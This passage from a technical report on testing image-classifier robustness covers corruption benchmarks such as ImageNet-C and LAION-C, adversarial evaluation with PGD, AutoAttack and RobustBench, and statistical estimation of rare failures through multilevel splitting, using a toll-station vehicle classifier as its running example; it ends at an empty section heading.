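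This result is narrow, partly because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, not especially blurred or foggy ones, so a model that handles fog well has no obvious advantage there. There was also little effective robustness to predict. Clean accuracy predicted the ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and among the more accurate models, the largest gains over expected accuracy were only about one or two percentage points. Taori and colleagues note that their result concerns an average over many corruptions and that individual corruptions may predict more. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with some natural changes, although training on them didn't make models much more robust to those changes.

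Hendrycks and other researchers replied with a test of real blur. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), they collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, pretraining and more varied augmentation, also helped on these photographs. This is good evidence that synthetic corruptions can identify methods that help against real blur, but it covers only one kind of corruption and doesn't show that the gains were equally large. Augmentation helped with the blurry photographs but not with a collection of shop fronts that differed in camera, year and country.

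Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to build sets of corruptions that better predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap and drew three from each. Across 21 models, the average performance drop on such a set had a mean correlation of 0.748 with the drops on five natural collections, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. The improvement is modest and doesn't hold for every collection. On ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.785 for the new sets and 0.857 for ImageNet-C.

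The figure of 0.857 doesn't show that training against noise will help with new photographs, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same photographs. Laugros and colleagues compared plain performance drops, without subtracting the part that clean accuracy explains. If more accurate models lose less on both tests, the drops are correlated even when special robustness training adds nothing. The two teams also used different models.

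In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. They found a strong correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and average performance on photographs taken in real bad weather. In this study, the synthetic corruptions imitate the kind of disturbance that the real photographs contain.

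Mintun and colleagues suggest that this kind of similarity could explain the whole disagreement. They didn't test the idea on real photographs, but the studies fit it fairly well. A toll company can therefore treat a model's performance on artificial blur as evidence of how it will handle blur from a shaking camera, especially if the company also tests the model on a few hundred photographs with real blur. It shouldn't expect the same test to predict how the model will handle new types of vehicle.

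### Current models and newer benchmarks

When Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, researchers trained most classifiers on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to these models. They easily found images similar to ImageNet-C's in LAION, a public collection of web images.

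*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) supports the idea that such exposure matters. SynCLR, a model trained on artificially generated pictures, had an accuracy of 80.5% on clean images, which fell to 43.2% with shot noise. MoCo v3, trained on real photographs, started lower at 76.7% but fell only to 57.1%. Generated pictures also differ from real ones in other ways, so their lack of corruptions may not explain the whole difference. Exposure is a problem only if the aim is to measure how models handle unfamiliar corruptions. A toll company, for example, can be satisfied with a model that copes with blur because it trained on blurred photographs.

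Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated photographs or covering it with stickers. They reduced the task to 16 broad classes so that people could take part, and 19 people did. Average accuracies over all distortions and severities were:

| | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA, the best model in the published table | 67.5% |
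| Best person | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Random guessing would score about 6%.

For 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks gave similar but not identical rankings. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way, was 0.66. If there were no ties, the benchmarks ranked about 17% of pairs in opposite orders.

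Li and colleagues also report that results vary more on LAION-C, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with an average of 10 on other benchmarks. The 27-point figure probably overstates how well LAION-C separates models. The average scores in their table run from 19.2% to 67.5%, and numbers within that range can't have a standard deviation above about 24 points, so the figure must include differences between severities or distortions.

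A high score on LAION-C doesn't always mean that a model recognises the object. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use what remains of the background. The distortions, such as turning an image into a mosaic, are also deliberately artificial. They help researchers compare how models handle unfamiliar images, but cameras in real use wouldn't produce them.

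ImageNet-C can still distinguish some models. *DINOv3* (2025) uses it to compare a new vision model with its rivals and reports that the new model is the most robust. For other purposes, much of the benchmark has become too easy. *SwordBench* (2026) tried 19 corruptions, including the extra four, and found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently reduced accuracy across models on the concepts it examined. It leaves out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object.

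No single benchmark has replaced ImageNet-C. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that let a model adjust to the images it receives in use, lists it among the widely used datasets. *Later Is Better* (2026) uses two newer collections, C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, the second of which has 12 corruptions and takes scene depth into account. At severity 5, two small models reached 47% to 51% on C-bar and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC, so both collections remain difficult for small models. *Later Is Better* calls them the harder suites, but this depends on the model, since Mintun and colleagues had matched C-bar to the difficulty of ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50.

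*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises fixed sets of corruptions for grouping them by benchmark design instead of by how a camera forms a picture. Studies of real lenses, sensors and image processors, such as the test of Lacroix's road detector, have a firmer physical basis. An engineer can still run the public ImageNet-C code on photographs from the toll station. But the requirement there is given in pixels of blur, so the engineer has to replace the five preset levels with values measured on the station's camera.

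## Searching for the worst perturbation with AutoAttack and RobustBench

ImageNet-C tests every model on the same corrupted pictures, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to changes that exploit its particular weak spots. To find these changes, called adversarial perturbations, testers search for the most damaging change to each picture within a fixed size limit. If the model gets the altered picture wrong, researchers call that picture an adversarial example.

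A very simple classifier shows why random noise is a poor substitute for a search. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. It answers "car" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. For one photograph of a car, the total is 0.5. If an engineer moves every value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically changes by about 0.017. If every value moves by the same amount in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 0.96 and the answer becomes "truck". Random noise would need an effect 29 times its typical size to change the answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, cite an earlier argument that neural networks are vulnerable for a similar reason, because they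 also behave largely linearly.

### The size limit and robust accuracy

Testers measure the size of a change with a norm, a formula that combines the changes to all the colour values into one number. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the individual changes, the two most common norms are:

ℓ∞ norm = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …

ℓ2 norm = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, every colour value may move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 instead restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A search could reach this limit by moving one value about 127 steps or by moving each of 3,072 values about 2.3 steps.

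Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly however they change within the limit. With x for a picture, y for its true label, f for the model and ε for the limit:

robust accuracy = (number of pictures for which f(z) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε) ÷ (number of pictures)

Since z can be the unaltered picture, any picture the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, and the difference between them is the worst-case drop in performance. ISO's draft standard uses the opposite of robust accuracy, the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation.

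A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation limit used to measure it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a method called FreeAT had a robust accuracy of about 40% at a limit of 8/255, 28% at 12/255 and zero at 16/255.

### From one gradient step to many

Nobody can try every picture within the limit, so testers treat the search as an optimisation problem. They choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and look for the change to the picture that makes the loss largest. They usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30.

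The gradient shows whether the loss would rise or fall if a colour value increased slightly. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, moving every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the simple classifier above, this step finds the worst possible change. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may no longer do so a few brightness steps later.

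Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ limit, the rule is:

next picture = Proj(current picture + α × sign(gradient of the loss))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the limit on the change is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, but Proj returns it to 108.

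PGD can still get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a picture with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the limit, so testers often restart it from several random points. More steps don't necessarily help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how thorough a search was.

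### Why the result is an upper bound

Suppose a toll-station model correctly classifies 1,920 of 2,000 clean photographs, and a search finds changes that make it misclassify 700 of those 1,920. The measured robust accuracy is 1,220 ÷ 2,000, or 61%. Anyone can confirm the 700 failures by running the model on the altered photographs, but a better search might find failures among the remaining 1,220. If it finds 200 more, the measured robust accuracy falls to 51%. Every finite search therefore gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on these photographs.

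A formal proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and a search for damaging perturbations gives an upper bound. Sometimes the two are close. Croce and Hein tested a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and the searches reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Most larger models have no such proof, so testers have only the upper bound.

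The bound applies only to the pictures tested. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 pictures, so a measured robust accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about three points even if the search were perfect.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Early tests often greatly overestimated robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, methods for making a model harder to fool, from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box searches, in which the searcher knows the model's design and parameters, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to a search without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

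The table gives four of their results, all at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' search | Accuracy under the new search |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, which change in jumps and so have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. PixelDefend "purifies" each picture with a second network before classification, and the long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish. An approximation worked here too. The last defence resizes each picture at random, so a gradient calculated for one size is unreliable at another. Averaging the gradient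 over many random sizes solved this.

Adversarial training worked much better. In this method, developers search for adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. A model trained this way kept an accuracy of 47% at the same limit. Adding thermometer encoding lowered the accuracy to 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak search used in training, which did not make the model robust to a stronger one.

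They list five signs that a search is failing because of masked gradients:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- A search without access to the model's parameters does better than one with access.
- The search doesn't reach 100% success even with no size limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger limit doesn't lead to more failures.

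The thermometer encoding paper had already reported one of these signs. Adversarial examples made for a different model reduced the accuracy of its adversarially trained model to 67%, but a white-box search reduced it only to 80%. The white-box search should have reduced accuracy at least as much, because it uses more information about the model.

Although the five signs can expose a bad test, their absence doesn't show that a test is good. Some researchers later treated it as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned.

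Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are searches designed for a particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Under the new attacks, most were no more accurate than an undefended model. Many developers had reused a search that had worked against an older defence.

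Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, and they needed only well-known techniques. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### AutoAttack's four searches

Croce and Hein wanted an automatic test anyway, as a minimum that every new defence should pass. They blamed many inflated results on badly chosen settings and on reliance on a single kind of search. AutoAttack, their answer, runs four searches with fixed settings:

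| Search | Method |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss |
| APGD-T | The same, with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer |
| Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients |

The automatic step size starts at twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising. After halving the step size, the program resumes from the picture that gave the highest loss.

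The new loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the correct class gets a probability of 0.73. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100, every answer stays the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient practically disappears. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

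DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class has a score of 9 and the next two have 6 and 3, the DLR is −3 ÷ 6, or −0.5. With scores of 900, 600 and 300, it is still −0.5. A positive value means the model's answer is wrong.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Average robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

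AutoAttack counts a picture as a failure if any of the four searches succeeds on it. This matters because searches with similar scores may succeed on different pictures. If two searches each break 50 of 100 pictures, the combined robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The following results, all for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, show how much the searches can differ:

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Reported by developers |
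|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Replacement training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The three gradient searches give results within half a point of each other against adversarial training. But APGD-CE finds almost no adversarial examples against neural level sets, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero nearly everywhere. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. FAB-T fails completely against this defence, while Square Attack, which needs no gradient, does best. Both k-winners-take-all and the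 replacement loss are among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose output involves no randomness. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the developers' own search, which used 180 restarts and far more computation, gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did.

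### The RobustBench leaderboard

Researchers can compare models' robust accuracies only if these were measured on the same pictures, with the same norm, limit and search. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes all four. It also provides the models, so others can repeat the test or try a better search.

According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying a picture, as well as models whose gradients are generally zero. The organisers explain that these features often make gradient searches harder without making the model much more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly because developers might otherwise tailor their defences to AutoAttack. As *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022)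 describes, the leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any search has found.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. These were the best in each category:

| Pictures | Limit | Best model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
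| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The MeanSparse method modifies a network's internal features after training. The rest of each name refers to the network's design.

In the first category, the model that made adversarial training popular in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top entry in late 2020 reached 65.87%, according to an old copy of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. A model from 2023 reached 71.07%. Ordinary training gives no protection. The old copy includes an ordinarily trained model with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

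Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stopped since. Bunzel notes that the newest model there dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has added. Researchers still use AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the benchmark's standard tool.

Making a model robust also reduces its clean accuracy. On average, robust models scored 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary models with exactly the same design, where Bunzel could find the ordinary model's clean accuracy. He criticises developers for rarely reporting this comparison, because a company needs it to decide whether the protection is worthwhile.

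### When AutoAttack overestimates robustness

For the kinds of model that RobustBench accepts, the known errors are mostly small. In the old copy of the leaderboard, five entries carry a note that the developers' own search beat AutoAttack, by 0.01 to 0.06 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a differently designed search, without restarts, gives the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack. This agreement is reassuring, although both methods could miss the same adversarial examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points to single searches that outperform AutoAttack's combination of four. One of them, LAFEAT, also uses the values in the network's hidden layers.

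Testers can introduce a larger error by shortening the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB-T and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which raises robust accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. This is harmless when every model in a comparison gets the same shortened test, but half a point can change a model's rank. The top two models were only 0.38 points apart in an earlier version of the leaderboard that Carlini quotes in *Initial Query*.

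The risk is greater for models with unusual components. Square Attack exposed the weakness of k-winners-take-all, but a defence could in principle withstand all four searches and still be vulnerable to a fifth. Randomised models also need special treatment, so Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for them, for example by averaging 20 calculations of the gradient at each step. They tested six such models, three of them at two different perturbation limits, for a total of nine tests. Every test gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases.

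Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this that a search tailored to each defence is indispensable. RobustBench argues on its website that such adaptive attacks take too much time and can't be standardised, but that a fixed test is accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which models may enter. The two positions are compatible for conventional networks with adversarial training, because different searches tend to give similar results on them. A new kind of defence needs more than a high AutoAttack score, and an engineer should also ask whether anyone independent has tried to break it.

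An automatic check can help decide which models need that effort. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes one that recognised masked gradients in 11 of 12 known cases, which is promising, though the sample is small. It also reports that ten leading CIFAR-10 models had an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 points when tested under several norms. A model that scores well under the ℓ∞ limit may therefore do worse under another.

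### Does the worst case matter without an attacker?

Random noise would practically never cause the failure that the search finds in one step for the simple classifier at the start of this section, so searching for such failures may seem pointless if nobody is trying to fool the system. In its draft, ISO recommends noise that can realistically occur for its ordinary tests of performance drop. But it also includes adversarial robustness in in-domain robustness, so it doesn't treat adversarial examples as outside a system's intended use.

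Defenders of such tests reply that adversarial examples reveal weaknesses that ordinary test pictures miss. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* argues that a model can have high test accuracy without learning features that work beyond its test data. RobustBench lists research linking robustness under these norms to better generalisation and to resistance against perturbations not seen in training.

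This reply is partly convincing. Real disturbances seldom change each pixel independently. A vibrating mast or dirt on a lens changes many pixels together, and such a pattern could hit a weak spot more often than random noise does. Engineers can learn from a search that a weak spot exists, but not how often real conditions will trigger it.

The size limits also exclude many natural faults. If clouds part and every colour value rises by nine steps, the change exceeds 8/255, although a person would hardly notice it. A pixel that dies and turns from white to black changes by 255 steps. A robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 doesn't guarantee any accuracy under either fault, so brightness changes and missing pixels need separate tests.

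A toll company that expects no tampering should also consider how much accuracy it would lose on clean pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit is wrong on 6.4% of them, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. The company would be unwise to accept roughly thirteen times as many everyday errors to prevent failures that may never occur. It could still run the search on its ordinary model to look for weak spots.

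If drivers do have a reason to cheat, the company needs a worst-case test, but not necessarily this one. A driver can alter the vehicle but usually not the image file, so one part of the photograph may change a lot while the rest stays the same. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out such large changes, so the engineer would have to define a limit that allows them.

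## Estimating how often random perturbations cause failure

To estimate how often ordinary noise or blur makes a model fail, an engineer has to test a sample of disturbances, so the estimate has a margin of error. This margin matters even in the simple blur test from the Confiance.ai process.

### The error bar on a measured drop

In that test, a blur of 2.0 pixels lowered the toll-station model's accuracy by 3.6 points, or 72 of 2,000 photographs, and the tolerance was 3.0 points. The margin of error on this drop depends on how many answers changed. Suppose the blur turned 100 correct answers wrong and 28 wrong answers correct. Score each photograph 1 if its answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop, (100 − 28) ÷ 2,000 = 0.036. The average squared score is 128 ÷ 2,000 = 0.064, because 1 and −1 both have a square of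 1. Then:

variance = 0.064 − 0.036² ≈ 0.0627

standard error = √(0.0627 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0056, or 0.56 points

95% interval = 3.6 ± 1.96 × 0.56, or about 2.5 to 4.7 points

If engineers repeated the test many times with new photographs, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true drop. This interval contains the tolerance of 3.0, so engineers can't yet tell whether the model would meet the requirement on the traffic as a whole.

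The calculation is "paired" because it compares each photograph with its own blurred copy. An engineer who has only the two accuracies might treat them as results from separate sets of photographs, which gives a larger standard error of 0.74 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because a photograph that the model gets wrong both with and without blur doesn't affect the drop in accuracy.

The verdict would be uncertain even with the most favourable split, in which 72 correct answers turned wrong and none went the other way, because the interval would still run from 2.8 to 4.4 points. The pass at 1.5 pixels, with a drop of 2.5 points, is no more certain, because its interval runs from 1.8 to 3.2 points at its narrowest.

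With the same proportions, the engineer would need about 6,700 photographs for the interval to exclude 3.0. With 2,000 photographs and a similar number of changed answers, the measured drop would have to be below about 1.9 points to show compliance and above about 4.1 to show a failure. The requirement should therefore cover results between these two values. If errors are dangerous, the company can require the whole interval to lie below the tolerance, so that the developer has to prove the model meets it.

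### What zero failures can show

This formula breaks down when no answer changes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Engineers can instead start from an unknown failure probability p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

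(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. After 2,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.15%, which allows 1,500 errors per million vehicles. To claim at most one failure in a million, an engineer needs about three million trials without a failure. At a hundredth of a second each, these trials take about eight hours. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4.7 million in total for the same claim.

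Estimating a small failure probability takes more trials than showing that it lies below a limit. For n trials and a failure probability of p, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1 ÷ √(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million trials, or more than 11 days at 100 trials per second.

### Many copies of a few photographs

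An engineer could run three million trials by adding 150,000 different noise patterns to each of 20 photographs. If the model never fails, this is strong evidence that such noise rarely causes failure on those 20 photographs. It is weak evidence about photographs of other vehicles, because the model may withstand noise on some photographs and not on others.

Suppose that 1% of all photographs fail under half of the noise patterns and the rest never fail. The overall failure probability is then 0.5%. But a sample of 20 photographs has an 82% chance of containing no vulnerable ones, in which case all three million trials on them succeed. If the engineer instead tests 2,000 different photographs with one noise pattern each, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.004%.

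For m photographs with k noisy copies each, the standard error of the overall failure rate is:

√(B ÷ m + W ÷ (m × k))

B is the variance of the failure probability between photographs, and W is the average variance between copies of the same photograph. Making more copies of each photograph reduces only the second term. In the example, the standard error is 0.16 points with one copy of each of the 2,000 photographs, and it would still be 0.11 points with unlimited copies.

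Real models show this unevenness. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 0.03 of the brightness range. On pictures that the model had classified correctly without noise, it was wrong in an average of 2.4% of trials, but for 6.5% of the pictures it was wrong in more than 5% of trials.

Such averages measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that the answer stays correct when a random perturbation comes from a stated distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes local robustness, which concerns one input, from total robustness, which averages over all the inputs the model will receive. A claim about the toll station's traffic concerns total robustness, so it needs many photographs from different days and cameras. Even 2,000 photographs from one foggy morning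 may all share the same weakness.

### Multilevel splitting

When failures are very rare, plain sampling needs too many samples to be practical. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) therefore used a version of adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that dates back to a 1951 study of particle transmission. It estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones that are easier to estimate.

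The method needs a number that shows how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. This margin, s, is negative while the answer stays the same and reaches zero when it changes. For one photograph and random noise, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 noise patterns from the assumed distribution, run the model on each noisy photograph and calculate s.
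2. Keep the 1,000 patterns with the highest s. The lowest value among them becomes the first level, which about one pattern in ten reaches.
3. Copy these 1,000 patterns at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change every copy in many small random steps, and undo any step that takes s below the level. An acceptance rule also keeps the patterns in the proportions that the assumed distribution requires. After enough steps, the copies are close to a fresh sample of noise that reaches the level.
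5. Set a higher level from the new sample and repeat until the level reaches zero. At that point, count the share of patterns that make the model fail.
6. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

Here is an invented example with six levels:

| Level | Margin s | Share of patterns from the previous level | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | −5.6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
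| 3 | −4.2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | −2.7 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | −1.3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 (failure) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A plain sample of 10,000 patterns would have had a 1% chance of containing a failure.

The small steps take most of the computing time, because each one needs a run of the model. With 1,000 steps per copy, a setting that Webb and colleagues used, the five rounds of changes in this example take 50 million runs, half the 100 million that plain sampling needs for a standard error of 10%. The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure probability adds 10 million runs to splitting but multiplies the runs for plain sampling by ten. At a probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes about 110 million runs and plain sampling takes 100 trillion.

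Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give a more favourable comparison for subset simulation, a closely related method. They estimate that it needs 100,000 samples instead of 10 million for a probability of one in 100,000. But this figure counts only 20,000 samples on each of five levels and leaves out any extra steps between them.

### How well it agrees with other methods

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes for 10 billion samples and still missed eight of the 172 violable properties. The failure probabilities of those eight were probably below about 3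 in 10 billion, by the 3 ÷ n rule. The two methods agreed closely where plain sampling found enough failures for a reliable estimate.

They also tested image classifiers with uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, each estimate for a network with about two million parameters took five to fifteen minutes, compared with about an hour for five million plain samples, and the two methods again gave similar estimates. They could be compared only on failures common enough for plain sampling to find. On CIFAR-10, the method needed more small steps than on MNIST to reach similar accuracy, probably because the images have about four times as many values.

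Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, reduced the computation needed by testing only whether the failure probability is below a critical value. ISO's draft standard sets the pass mark for such methods in the same way. Their program can work with as few as two noise patterns. It repeatedly discards the pattern further from failure and replaces it with an altered copy of the other. The copy must be closer to failure than the pattern it replaces.

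Over a long run, each replacement shrinks the remaining share of noise by roughly 40%. The program needs 46 replacements on average to reach a failure with a probability of one in 10 billion. It makes up to 64 and certifies the photograph if it finds no failure. When the failure probability is exactly at the critical value of one in 10 billion, the chance of a wrong certificate is 1%. This guarantee assumes that every replacement is an independent sample, but the program only approximates one by taking a few dozen small steps.

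Tit and colleagues compared the program with a formal verifier on 225 combinations of a safety property and an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, using the same networks that CEA-List tested for symmetry. The verifier reached a decision in 219 cases, and the program agreed in 210 of them. In the other nine, the program certified a network that the verifier had not. Tit and colleagues conclude that the critical probability, 10⁻⁵⁰, was still too high to catch these failures. If so, the program was right that random inputs would cause failure with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, but it hadn't proved that failure was impossible. The program may instead have explored too little of the input space. It made the same decisions in ten runs, which is consistent with either explanation.

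On handwritten digits, the program was compared with a verifier that can prove robustness, but not for every robust input. With noise of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, the verifier certified 22% of the digits and the program certified 85%. The share of digits with no adversarial example probably lies between these figures, a much wider range than for the MNIST model in the AutoAttack tests.

The program also worked on large ImageNet classifiers. With a noise limit of 0.02 and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, it certified 81% of the pictures for ResNet-50 and 71% for the smaller MobileNet. It needed only about 1,400 to 1,500 runs per picture, while the 3 ÷ n rule would require three quadrillion. However, it tested only 100 pictures per network, so the 71% has a margin of error of about nine points, which splitting can't reduce.

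### When splitting goes wrong

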